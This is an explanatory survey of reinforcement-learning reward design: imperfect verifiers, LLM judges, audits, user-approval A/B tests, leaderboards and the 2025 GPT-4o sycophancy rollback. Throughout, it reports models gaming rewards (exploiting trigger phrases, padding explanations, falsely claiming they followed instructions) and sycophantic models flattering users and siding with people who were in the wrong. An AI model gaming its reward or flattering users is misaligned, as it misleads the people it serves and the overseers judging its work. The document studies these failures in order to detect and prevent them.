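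Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar contrast on medical, legal and financial questions, where judges graded answers against lists of criteria. Policies trained with two inexpensive choices of judge scored an average of 1 to 3 points lower than those trained with the best judge, and estimated grading costs were about 99% lower than with frontier models. But when Qwen3 8B was trained with itself as the judge, it ended up worse than before training. That judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.76 measured against frontier models' verdicts. Gemma 4 26B also had an F1 score of 0.76 on hard medical questions, but training with it as the judge produced one of the best policies.

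Results for random errors also vary with the policy. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used a penalty for moving away from the starting model and left out clipping, which limits the size of each update. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

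Some of the apparent tolerance may come from the choice of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but had little effect on Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. If nearly any reward improves a model's score, the improvement is weak evidence of the verifier's quality. Researchers disagree about why random rewards help Qwen. One possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text.

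### Errors that a policy can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier errors with errors tied to a feature of the answer. They trained policies to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because software can check these sums perfectly, they could introduce one kind of error at a time and still measure the policy's true accuracy.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
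|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

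Qwen started at 20.6% and OLMo at 16.2%. Consistent false negatives did little harm because the policy could avoid them, for instance by switching format. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then went on improving.

Consistent false positives were much more damaging. An invented example shows why J doesn't predict this. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, of which 20 are right and 80 are wrong, and four of the wrong ones contain a phrase that the verifier always accepts. The false positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95, which looks excellent. But answers with the phrase earn 1 point each, while the others average 0.21, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, the verifier accepts everything, so the false positive rate is 100%, J is 0, and the policy can learn nothing more from the rewards.

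The effect on accuracy depends on what else changes along with the phrase. Policies that learned the opening word put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, so they kept what they had learned and stopped improving. Policies that learned the programming word began writing something like code and making up its output. Egashira and colleagues therefore measure whether answers containing a trigger are more or less accurate than other answers to the same problem. Triggers that appear in more accurate answers tend to make training stall, while common triggers that appear in less accurate answers make it collapse.

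Whether a verifier's error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the verifier. One phrase appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers and was associated with below-average accuracy, and rewarding it drove accuracy down to 2%. Another had almost the same association with poor answers but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial answers, and accuracy still reached 89% when it was rewarded. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming word during training, so this error didn't harm it. The policies also didn't exploit the word when the verifier accepted it only half the time.

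Lowering the verifier's initial error rate can even make the result worse. The researchers halved the range of near misses it accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. Accuracy fell further, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Gupta and Joshi report similar outcomes from errors that researchers did not plant. One LLM judge tended to accept a generic opening phrase, and 94% of the policy's outputs became that phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a third study, using a scorer of reasoning steps to reward whole answers cut accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%. By contrast, weak program tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems essentially unchanged. The tests accepted some wrong programs, but the policy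 did not learn to write more of them over 800 training steps.

The distinction between random and exploitable errors explains most of the disagreement. A policy can't learn to cause a random reversal, so the reversals in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* mainly weakened the training signal. The paper's 4-billion-parameter judge may have made errors that its policy could learn to cause, which would explain why the reward rose as accuracy fell. The distinction doesn't explain why Llama collapsed under random noise, or why OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half its right answers at random.

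### What this suggests about preference models

A preference model's mistakes about correctness are more likely to be exploitable than a rule-based checker's. Many of the preference model's mistakes correlate with length, formatting, jargon or a confident tone, which a policy can produce whether or not its answer is right. This comparison is an inference from separate findings. A direct test would train one copy of a policy on a preference model and another on a verifier that makes random errors equally often.

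Several findings support the inference. In RM-Bench, a leading reward model usually preferred a wrong mathematics answer to a correct one when the wrong answer had the richer style. In Wen and colleagues' study, training raised human approval without making answers more correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy learned from scores for its reasoning steps, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in LLM judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.

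Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues measured this kind of exploitation exactly in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request, and used software to calculate which features of the request had decided the outcome. One verifier checked whether the features in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, which raised the verifier's score to 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

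Padding of this kind resembles the longer and more detailed answers that preference models often favour. But an experiment by Egashira and colleagues suggests that errors based on length aren't always easy to exploit. Their verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, and in most runs this only delayed learning. A preference for longer answers might be easier to exploit, because the policy's reward could rise a little with each addition, without the answer having to fall within a narrow range.

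Yin and colleagues found that a modern reward model trained mathematics policies almost as well as an answer key did, which is also evidence against a simple version of the inference. One explanation is that careful, detailed answers are often right. A policy that learns to write them may become more accurate at first, then stall once all its answers look careful. We should therefore expect training on a preference model to make accuracy stall more often than collapse, unless the style it rewards goes with worse answers.

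Verifiers are proxies too, so calling a scorer a verifier doesn't make it safe to train on. An LLM judge that accepts a stock phrase as a correct answer may be worse than a good preference model. But the two kinds of scorer can also differ in which errors they make, not just how many. A rule-based checker that often rejects right answers over formatting may be a better choice for training than a more accurate scorer whose few errors all favour a style the policy can adopt.

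A developer can look for such errors before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each of their verifiers pairs of explanations of known quality, then recorded how often it preferred the worse one and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. They also ran a short pilot to see how often every answer in a group got the same reward. Together, these measurements predicted whether a policy would pad its explanations, stop learning, learn less or train normally, but they didn't reliably predict how much accuracy it would lose.

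### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, published a more general analysis in September. They assume that the verifier never rejects a right answer, so every answer it accepts is either right or an accepted error. Let $A$ be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are right is

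$$C = A(1-q)$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers at first and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are right. Later it accepts 80%, but 60% of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of right answers has fallen to 32%.

The rate of change shows when this happens:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = (1-q)\frac{dA}{dt} - A\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain in correctness from accepting more answers, and the second is the loss as errors make up more of the accepted ones. Reward rises and correctness falls whenever acceptance grows and the loss exceeds the gain. At the start of the example, each extra point of acceptance adds 0.8 points of correctness, and each extra point in $q$ removes 0.5. Correctness therefore falls if $q$ rises by more than 1.6 points for each extra point of acceptance.

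Training on an imperfect verifier can make errors a larger share of the accepted answers for two reasons. First, the more wrong answers the policy already produces that the verifier accepts, the more of its reward comes from them, and the more strongly training reinforces them. Second, a change that makes right answers more likely can increase the likelihood of accepted wrong answers even more. In a simulation where 10% of accepted answers were wrong at first, reward and correctness both rose. When the share started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

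The training record can't show which of these is happening. If the verifier gives the same verdicts when every accepted answer is right as when a third of them are wrong, the policy will write the same answers and earn the same rewards in both cases, so a monitor that relies on those verdicts can't tell the cases apart. Moya and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, no correction based only on this record can guarantee fewer errors without sometimes reducing right answers instead. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't guarantee this either. Developers need some independent information about which accepted answers are right.

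### Correcting training with audited answers

Moya and colleagues get this information from audits, which give the true label of some accepted answers. Simply training the policy to avoid the audited errors could also suppress right answers that resemble them. Their method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Let $g$ be the direction in which changing the policy raises acceptance fastest, and $h$ the direction that raises the probability of audited errors fastest. Training then follows

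$$g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The part in brackets is what remains of $h$ after removing its overlap with $g$. For small steps, moving against it lowers the probability of audited errors without changing overall acceptance. Since every accepted answer is either right or wrong, any reduction in accepted errors comes with an equal gain in right answers.

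The team tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it would satisfy the verifier. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right. The share of right answers was 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter of them were.

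These gains are large, but the setting was very favourable. It had one obvious error to learn, so even partial audits would include many examples of it. A real policy might make many different errors, some too rare for an audit to catch, and human auditors would sometimes mislabel answers. The guarantee also weakens when the verifier rejects correct answers, because total correctness can then fall even as accepted errors become rarer.

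Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step rescued most policies that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The policies usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working.

Other corrections estimate the verifier's error rates and adjust the rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that *Noise-corrected GRPO* does this for random errors and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with real reward models, but they found no test of such corrections against false positives that a policy can exploit. Repairs to the verifier may not last. In one study, training a judge on known exploits prevented the collapses seen earlier, but a new search still found inputs that fooled it.

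Human audits on the scale of these experiments would be expensive. Each run in Egashira and colleagues' experiment produced about 128,000 answers, so checking every tenth step would mean checking about 12,800 answers. At $7.50 each, the price per claim in the fact-checking project described earlier, that would cost about $96,000.

Detecting the problem takes far fewer audits than correcting it. By checking a random sample of 100 accepted answers, a developer can estimate what share of accepted answers are correct, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Comparing a sample from early in training with a later one would clearly show a fall from 90% to 60% correct, even if the reward had risen throughout.

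## Releasing and ranking models by user approval

When training ends, a developer must decide whether the new model is better than the one people already use. Many companies run an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and the rest keep the old one. The company then compares how often each group clicks thumbs up or comes back the next day. Public leaderboards also use votes to rank models from competing companies. If a developer chooses the worse model because users approved of it more, every user gets that model.

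### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and trained it on more recent data.

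Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its guidelines for model behaviour discourage it.

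OpenAI launched the model because of positive signals from users, and later said this decision was wrong. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

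OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to its testers' impressions, let some users try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

### What caused the flattery

OpenAI knows first-hand which reward it added, which tests it ran and why it launched, but it is less sure why the model became sycophantic and calls its explanation an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It has not published a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward,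 so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

Later reporting was more definite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

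The return rate casts doubt on one of the proposed remedies. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But if people also returned more often to the flattering model, measuring their satisfaction over a longer period might not reveal the problem either.

The rollback also left some of the sycophancy in place. OpenAI restored a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with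 users and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Some users did notice the flattery in April and began complaining almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". The flattery is obvious to someone who asks that question already knowing the right answer, but it is much harder to spot for someone asking about a business they really hope to open.

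### Advice that people prefer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured this problem in personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They put 3,027 requests for advice to 11 models. Each request already had an answer from a professional columnist or a highly rated reply from a Reddit user. A language model then labelled whether each reply endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do.

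The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The underlying figures show that this is a gap in percentage points, although the wording suggests a ratio. Human replies endorsed the user 39% of the time, so a rate 49% higher would be only 58%. An earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), lists rates of 77% to 94% for the individual models. These average 87%, about 48 percentage points above the human rate and 2.2 times as high.

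These rates cover only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, and most replies did neither. Across all replies, the models clearly endorsed the user about 25% of the time, compared with 12% for people. That is still about twice as often, but the gap is only 13 points.

Siding with someone is not necessarily a mistake, so the team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The readers' verdicts are the closest thing the study has to an answer key, but they are much weaker evidence than a calculation anyone can check, and they may reflect the values of the forum's users.

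In three experiments, 2,405 people either read a reply to a dispute or discussed one of their own with a chatbot. For the 800 people in the live chats, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Compared with the people it criticised, those it supported felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

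The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous disputes for the live chats, and nobody had established who was right in them. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the preference may be dislike of a chatbot that always finds fault. The other two experiments are better evidence that people prefer bad advice, because participants imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. They still rated the supportive reply higher, and it had a larger effect on how right they felt.

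Participants also showed little sign of recognising the bias. In the live chats, 7% of those who talked to the supportive version spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the critical one.

### Why more ratings would not reveal the problem

An A/B test can reward worse advice. In an invented example, 100 people ask a chatbot whether they were right in a quarrel, and 30 of them were wrong. The old and new models both support the 70 who were right, but the new model supports more of the 30 who were wrong than the old one does. If users give a thumbs up to 80% of replies that support them and 50% of replies that don't, the new model gets a higher approval rate.

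| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| People in the wrong whom the model supports | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Correct verdicts | 90% | 75% |
| Thumbs up | 74% | 78.5% |

The new model gives two and a half times as many wrong verdicts, yet its approval rises by 4.5 points. Testing it on a million users would measure that rise more precisely but wouldn't reveal the cause. Clearer writing could raise approval by the same amount without changing any verdicts. To tell these causes apart, the developer needs to know which users were in the wrong, which the ratings don't record.

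Asking people to explain their ratings might not help much either, since a user who thinks the chatbot was fair will probably say so. An independent reader would have to judge the quarrel, ideally after hearing from both people.

Developers can catch some bad advice without deciding who was right in a dispute. If a model tells each of two people that they were right and the other was wrong, at least one verdict must be mistaken. *When the market asks no price* cites a benchmark called ELEPHANT, in which models affirmed both sides of moral conflicts in 48% of cases.

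### How public rankings work

Public leaderboards collect votes on many models. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a user types a request and compares answers from two unnamed models. The site reveals the names after the vote, as *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT a major 'creativity' upgrade* (Tom's Guide) describes. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from swaying voters but doesn't help them spot factual errors.

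The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies most preference models. Here each model has one strength across all its answers, usually on a scale borrowed from chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A small lead can be enough for first place. When the company xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it was 31 points ahead of the best model from any other company, according to TestingCatalog's *xAI launches Grok 4.1 across Grok and X apps*. A lead of that size means winning about 54% of direct comparisons.

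Voters often favour long, heavily formatted answers, so the site also publishes ratings adjusted for style. The adjustment adds the difference in style between the two answers to the calculation:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a model's strength, $z$ measures a style feature such as the length of an answer, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters favour that feature. The site estimates $s$ and $\gamma$ together from the votes and ranks the models by $s$. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, so the total inside the brackets is about 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 means A would win about 53% of votes if the answers were equally long.

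The adjustment corrects only for features that someone has chosen to measure, typically length, headings, lists and bold text, so it can miss flattery or a convincing mistake in a short, plain answer. It can also overcorrect. If longer answers win partly because they are more complete, it will treat some of that advantage as style.

### First by votes, lower on tests

OpenAI released another version of GPT-4o in November 2024. Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* reports that this version rose from second to first place in Chatbot Arena after more than 8,000 votes, both with and without the style adjustment. In the mathematics category, it rose from fourth to third.

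On tests with known answers, several of its scores fell. The table shows results that the company published in OpenAI's *simple-evals*.

| Test | August 2024 version | November 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.9 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.7 | 85.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 90.2 |
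| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 79.8 | 81.5 |

BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis also found a decline, from 51% to 39% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Digital Trends' *Analysis suggests OpenAI flagship model only performs like the mini version* quotes the company advising developers not to move work to the new version without careful testing.

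The research group Epoch AI found a smaller drop. Its *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* lists a score of 50% on the hardest MATH problems for the November version, while its *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* lists 53% for the predecessor. On Epoch's overall index, the November version was slightly ahead, at 129 to 127. The evidence for a decline is therefore fairly good in mathematics and science but weak for the model's overall ability.

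The votes and the tests may also have been for different versions, since the version previously second on the leaderboard might not have been the August release. There is also no evidence that training on approval lowered the scores, and Artificial Analysis suspected that OpenAI had switched to a smaller model. Still, a developer who picked the November version for scientific work because it ranked first would probably have got less accurate answers than with the August one.

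### What votes can measure

OpenAI had advertised the November version mainly as better at creative writing, and its Chatbot Arena score for creative writing rose from 1365 to 1402. No test in the table could have detected that improvement, because a short story has no correct answer to check against. The votes and the tests may both have been accurate, since the model could have improved at writing while getting worse at math.

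The same is true of many everyday requests, such as making a letter sound warmer. Voters also submit new requests every day, including kinds that no test designer thought of, so a model can't rely on memorised answers. Fixed tests eventually become too easy to separate the best models, which OpenAI believes has happened with MGSM and DROP.

Votes also detect some faults well. OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and people readily notice when a model ignores their instructions or refuses a reasonable request. Even the complaints that GPT-5 was cold are useful evidence, since careful advice does little good if people stop asking for it. Past votes help predict what users will like, as Frick and colleagues found with PPE.

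An overall ranking mixes requests that voters can judge well with ones they can't, such as medical questions, so a model can rise while its medical answers get worse.

### What to report before a release

A developer can measure sycophancy and still release a more sycophantic model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test, based on Sharma and colleagues' work, in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 gave a sycophantic reply 7% of the time. For Grok 4.1, the rate was 19% when the model reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't, even though xAI had trained it to be less sycophantic.

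Users preferred the new model to its predecessor in about 65% of blind comparisons before the release, and it took first place on LMArena, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd, as heise online's *Grok 4.1 aims to be more emotional, creative, and factually accurate* reports. It also made fewer factual errors, according to TestingCatalog, so it wasn't less accurate in every respect. xAI doesn't explain in the model card why it considered the higher sycophancy rate acceptable.

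A release decision should report these results separately, each next to the current model's result:

- **User approval**, by type of request, with and without a style adjustment. Return rates belong here too, since people may return to a model because it flatters them.
- **Correctness** on questions with known answers, by subject, including any scores that fell.
- **Sycophancy**, including how often the model abandons a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one, and how often it supports both sides of the same dispute.
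- **Testers' concerns**, including vague ones, with what the developer did about each.
- **Limits set before testing**, stating which results would block the release however much users like the model.

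## Using approval and correctness together

Someone planning a weekend in Lisbon wants a reply that is pleasant and gives the museum's correct opening hours. A release report can list approval and correctness separately, but a system that returns one answer, or trains on one reward, needs a rule for combining them.

### Adding the scores

Suppose a wrong answer has a predicted approval of 3.0 and a right one has 1.5. The right answer scores higher only if the bonus for correctness exceeds the 1.5-point gap in approval. A 1-point bonus raises its score to 2.5, which is still too low, while a 2-point bonus raises it to 3.5.

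Preference scores have no fixed range, so a developer can't know the largest gap in advance. A bonus that is large enough for the policy's current answers may also become too small during training, because the policy can get the bonus only once per answer but can keep increasing its preference scores.

Rescaling approval to run from 0 to 1 fixes this. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) consider a sum that weights correctness by $\alpha$ and the other score by $1-\alpha$. With both scores between 0 and 1, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one if $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

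### Requiring correctness first

A correctness gate discards the answers that the verifier rejects and uses approval to choose among the rest. In the example, it picks the right answer no matter how much people like the wrong one.

The gate also discards every right answer that the verifier rejects by mistake. If that happens here, the system must either return nothing or fall back on approval and return the wrong answer. When the two scores are added instead, a wrongly rejected answer can still win if its approval is high enough.

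This problem can be large. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested possible gates on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically.

| Gate | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule-based checker | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Strictest rule-based checker | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, lowest threshold | 8.3% | 46.4% |
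| AceMath-7B-RM, highest threshold | 37.6% | 18.1% |

The best rule works well as a filter if the system can sample again after a rejection. AceMath-7B-RM rejects far fewer correct answers at its lowest threshold, but it then accepts almost half of the incorrect ones.

In training, a gate can be softer. *What Broke & Why*, a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, replaces a simple sum with

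$$R = R_{\text{goal}} + g(R_{\text{goal}}) \times (\text{other rewards})$$

where $g$ is near 0 for a wrong answer and larger for a right one. For a search agent, *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses $g = F_1 \times \sigma(F_1)$, where $F_1$ scores the answer from 0 to 1. A completely wrong answer earns nothing for citing its sources or keeping its costs down. But one that scores 0.5 still gets 31% of those extra rewards, compared with 73% for a perfect answer.

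Pronesti and colleagues rank a group of answers by correctness first and by the other score second, then space the advantages evenly from 2 down to −2. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.95 and 0.2. Their advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2 in that order, so training makes the wrong answer that scored 0.95 less likely, even though its score is the highest. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using several ways of combining correctness with the other score.

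| Reward | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 37.4% |
| Learned score only | 36.4% |
| Sum, 20% weight on the verifier | 36.0% |
| Sum, equal weights | 37.5% |
| Sum, 80% weight on the verifier | 39.5% |
| Correctness first, then learned score | 42.1% |

The strict priority for correctness, which Pronesti and colleagues credit, can't be the whole explanation, because a sum with 80% of the weight on the verifier also ranks every right answer above every wrong one if the learned score runs from 0 to 1. The even spacing may have helped, and each result comes from one training run. The learned score rated reasoning steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about general approval.

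A gate doesn't stop a policy from exploiting the learned score. When the team trained for three times as long, the average learned score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers nearly doubled in length. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 points for an equally weighted sum.

### When every answer passes

If the verifier gives every answer in a group the same verdict, only the second score separates them. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can distort training when software standardises each reward within its group. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are right, but one earns 0.01 less than the others for being slightly too long. Its standardised score is −2.47. In a group with four right answers of acceptable length and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −1.87. Training therefore penalises the slightly long right answer more than a wrong one.

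Tao and colleagues squeeze the reward model's scores into narrow bands, for example 0.95 to 1.05 for accepted answers and −0.05 to 0.05 for rejected ones, so the policy can learn even from a group in which every answer failed. Trained this way on easily checked problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 66.3% of hard-to-check ones, compared with 57.1% with the verifier alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. They also found that ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones.

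The two results probably differ because the second scores measured different things. Tao and colleagues used a reward model built for mathematics, which can often be used to identify which rejected answer is closest to correct, or was wrongly rejected. A length reward provides little of this information. A developer should use the second score to rank equally correct answers only if the differences it rewards are worth learning.

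### Keeping the scores apart by task

*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) takes the simple approach mentioned earlier. It uses a rule to score answers that software can check and a reward model to score open-ended ones. It never adds the two scores, so approval can't outweigh correctness on a mathematics problem.

Leng and colleagues' experiment suggests why different tasks need different rewards. They trained one model on mathematics, code, instructions and writing, adding a length reward for every task and a reward model's score for writing. Dropping these extra rewards raised mathematics results by 7.9 points but lowered writing results by 5.3. They then adjusted the extra rewards so that they could never reverse the main reward's ranking of answers. By default, they also ignored the extra rewards when comparing answers with a perfect main score. This gave a better average result than leaving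 the extra rewards unchanged or dropping them.

Sorting by task fails if the developer treats a factual question as open-ended, because the answer is then scored only on approval. It also can't handle the Lisbon request, where the same reply needs both a fact check and a judgement of tone.

### Splitting a judgement into points

A rubric lists separate criteria for one answer, and an LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each of them. Plesner and colleagues used rubrics as rewards for their medical, legal and financial questions. On the medical ones, the reward was

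$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Negative weights penalise faults.

A rubric for the Lisbon request might give 5 points for correct opening hours, 3 for a sensible walking route and 2 for a friendly tone. A friendly reply with a good route but the wrong hours would score 5 out of 10, the same as a curt reply that gives only the correct hours. The rubric shows how much each quality counts, but because it adds up the points, enough minor strengths can still outweigh a serious mistake.

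The verdicts also need checking. Plesner and colleagues used frontier models as the reference for their judges, and two experts who reviewed 50 of one model's verdicts found no errors. That is reassuring, but it is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. As described earlier, a judge that agrees well with the reference can still be a poor one to train on.

### Judges that run code

In October 2026, Liu and Wang released ReVeR, a rubric system that puts hard requirements first. One 4-billion-parameter model writes the rubric from the request alone, so the criteria can't depend on the candidate answers. Another judges each answer separately. Each hard requirement is worth 1 point, and all the graded qualities, such as style, are together worth less than 1, so they matter only between answers that satisfy the same number of hard requirements.

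The ReVeR judge can write and run a short program. In one test, the user asked for a reply with at least 15 uses of the letter p. One reply had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR counted them and chose the first in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a judge that only reads the replies, had written down the same requirement but chose the second reply every time.

Using ReVeR to choose among 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on IFEval to 85.1%, 9.8 points higher than with a single answer. This was 67% of the gain a perfect selector would have achieved, compared with 41% for the best competing method.

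The benefit of counting was clearer in training. A policy trained with Rubric-ARM raised its win rate on a chat benchmark from 52.9% to 62.0%, but its IFEval score fell from 77.0% to 73.8%. It had learned to say that it had followed the instructions, and did so explicitly in 56 of its 541 IFEval answers, compared with one before training. Such claims don't affect the result of a program that counts words. Policies trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims and improved on IFEval.

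Code can't confirm a museum's opening hours, though. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, ReVeR chose the right answer only 59% to 64% of the time. Its rubrics covered only 31% of the criteria that experts wrote for chat requests and 47% of those for instruction following. A judge with search could look up missing facts, but the search-based checkers described earlier still accepted many unsupported claims.

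### Finding the errors that training will exploit

Expert labels can correct a judge before training, but a random sample may miss the errors that matter most. In theory, training on a reward $r$ with the usual penalty ends at the policy

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.25, one undeserved point multiplies the odds of an answer by about 55. A fault that affects 1% of answers would then affect about 36% after training. Eight random answers from the original model would contain no example of the fault about 92% of the time.

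*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, a way to choose which answers experts should label. The developer first trains a trial copy of the model on the uncorrected judge, then samples from that copy with extra weight on its less likely answers. Formally, an answer's sampling weight is proportional to the highest probability it could reach after training on any score close to the judge's. Experts label the sampled answers, and the developer uses those labels to revise the judge before the real training run. The method directs expert time to answers that training might make common, but it doesn't make training rely less on the judge.

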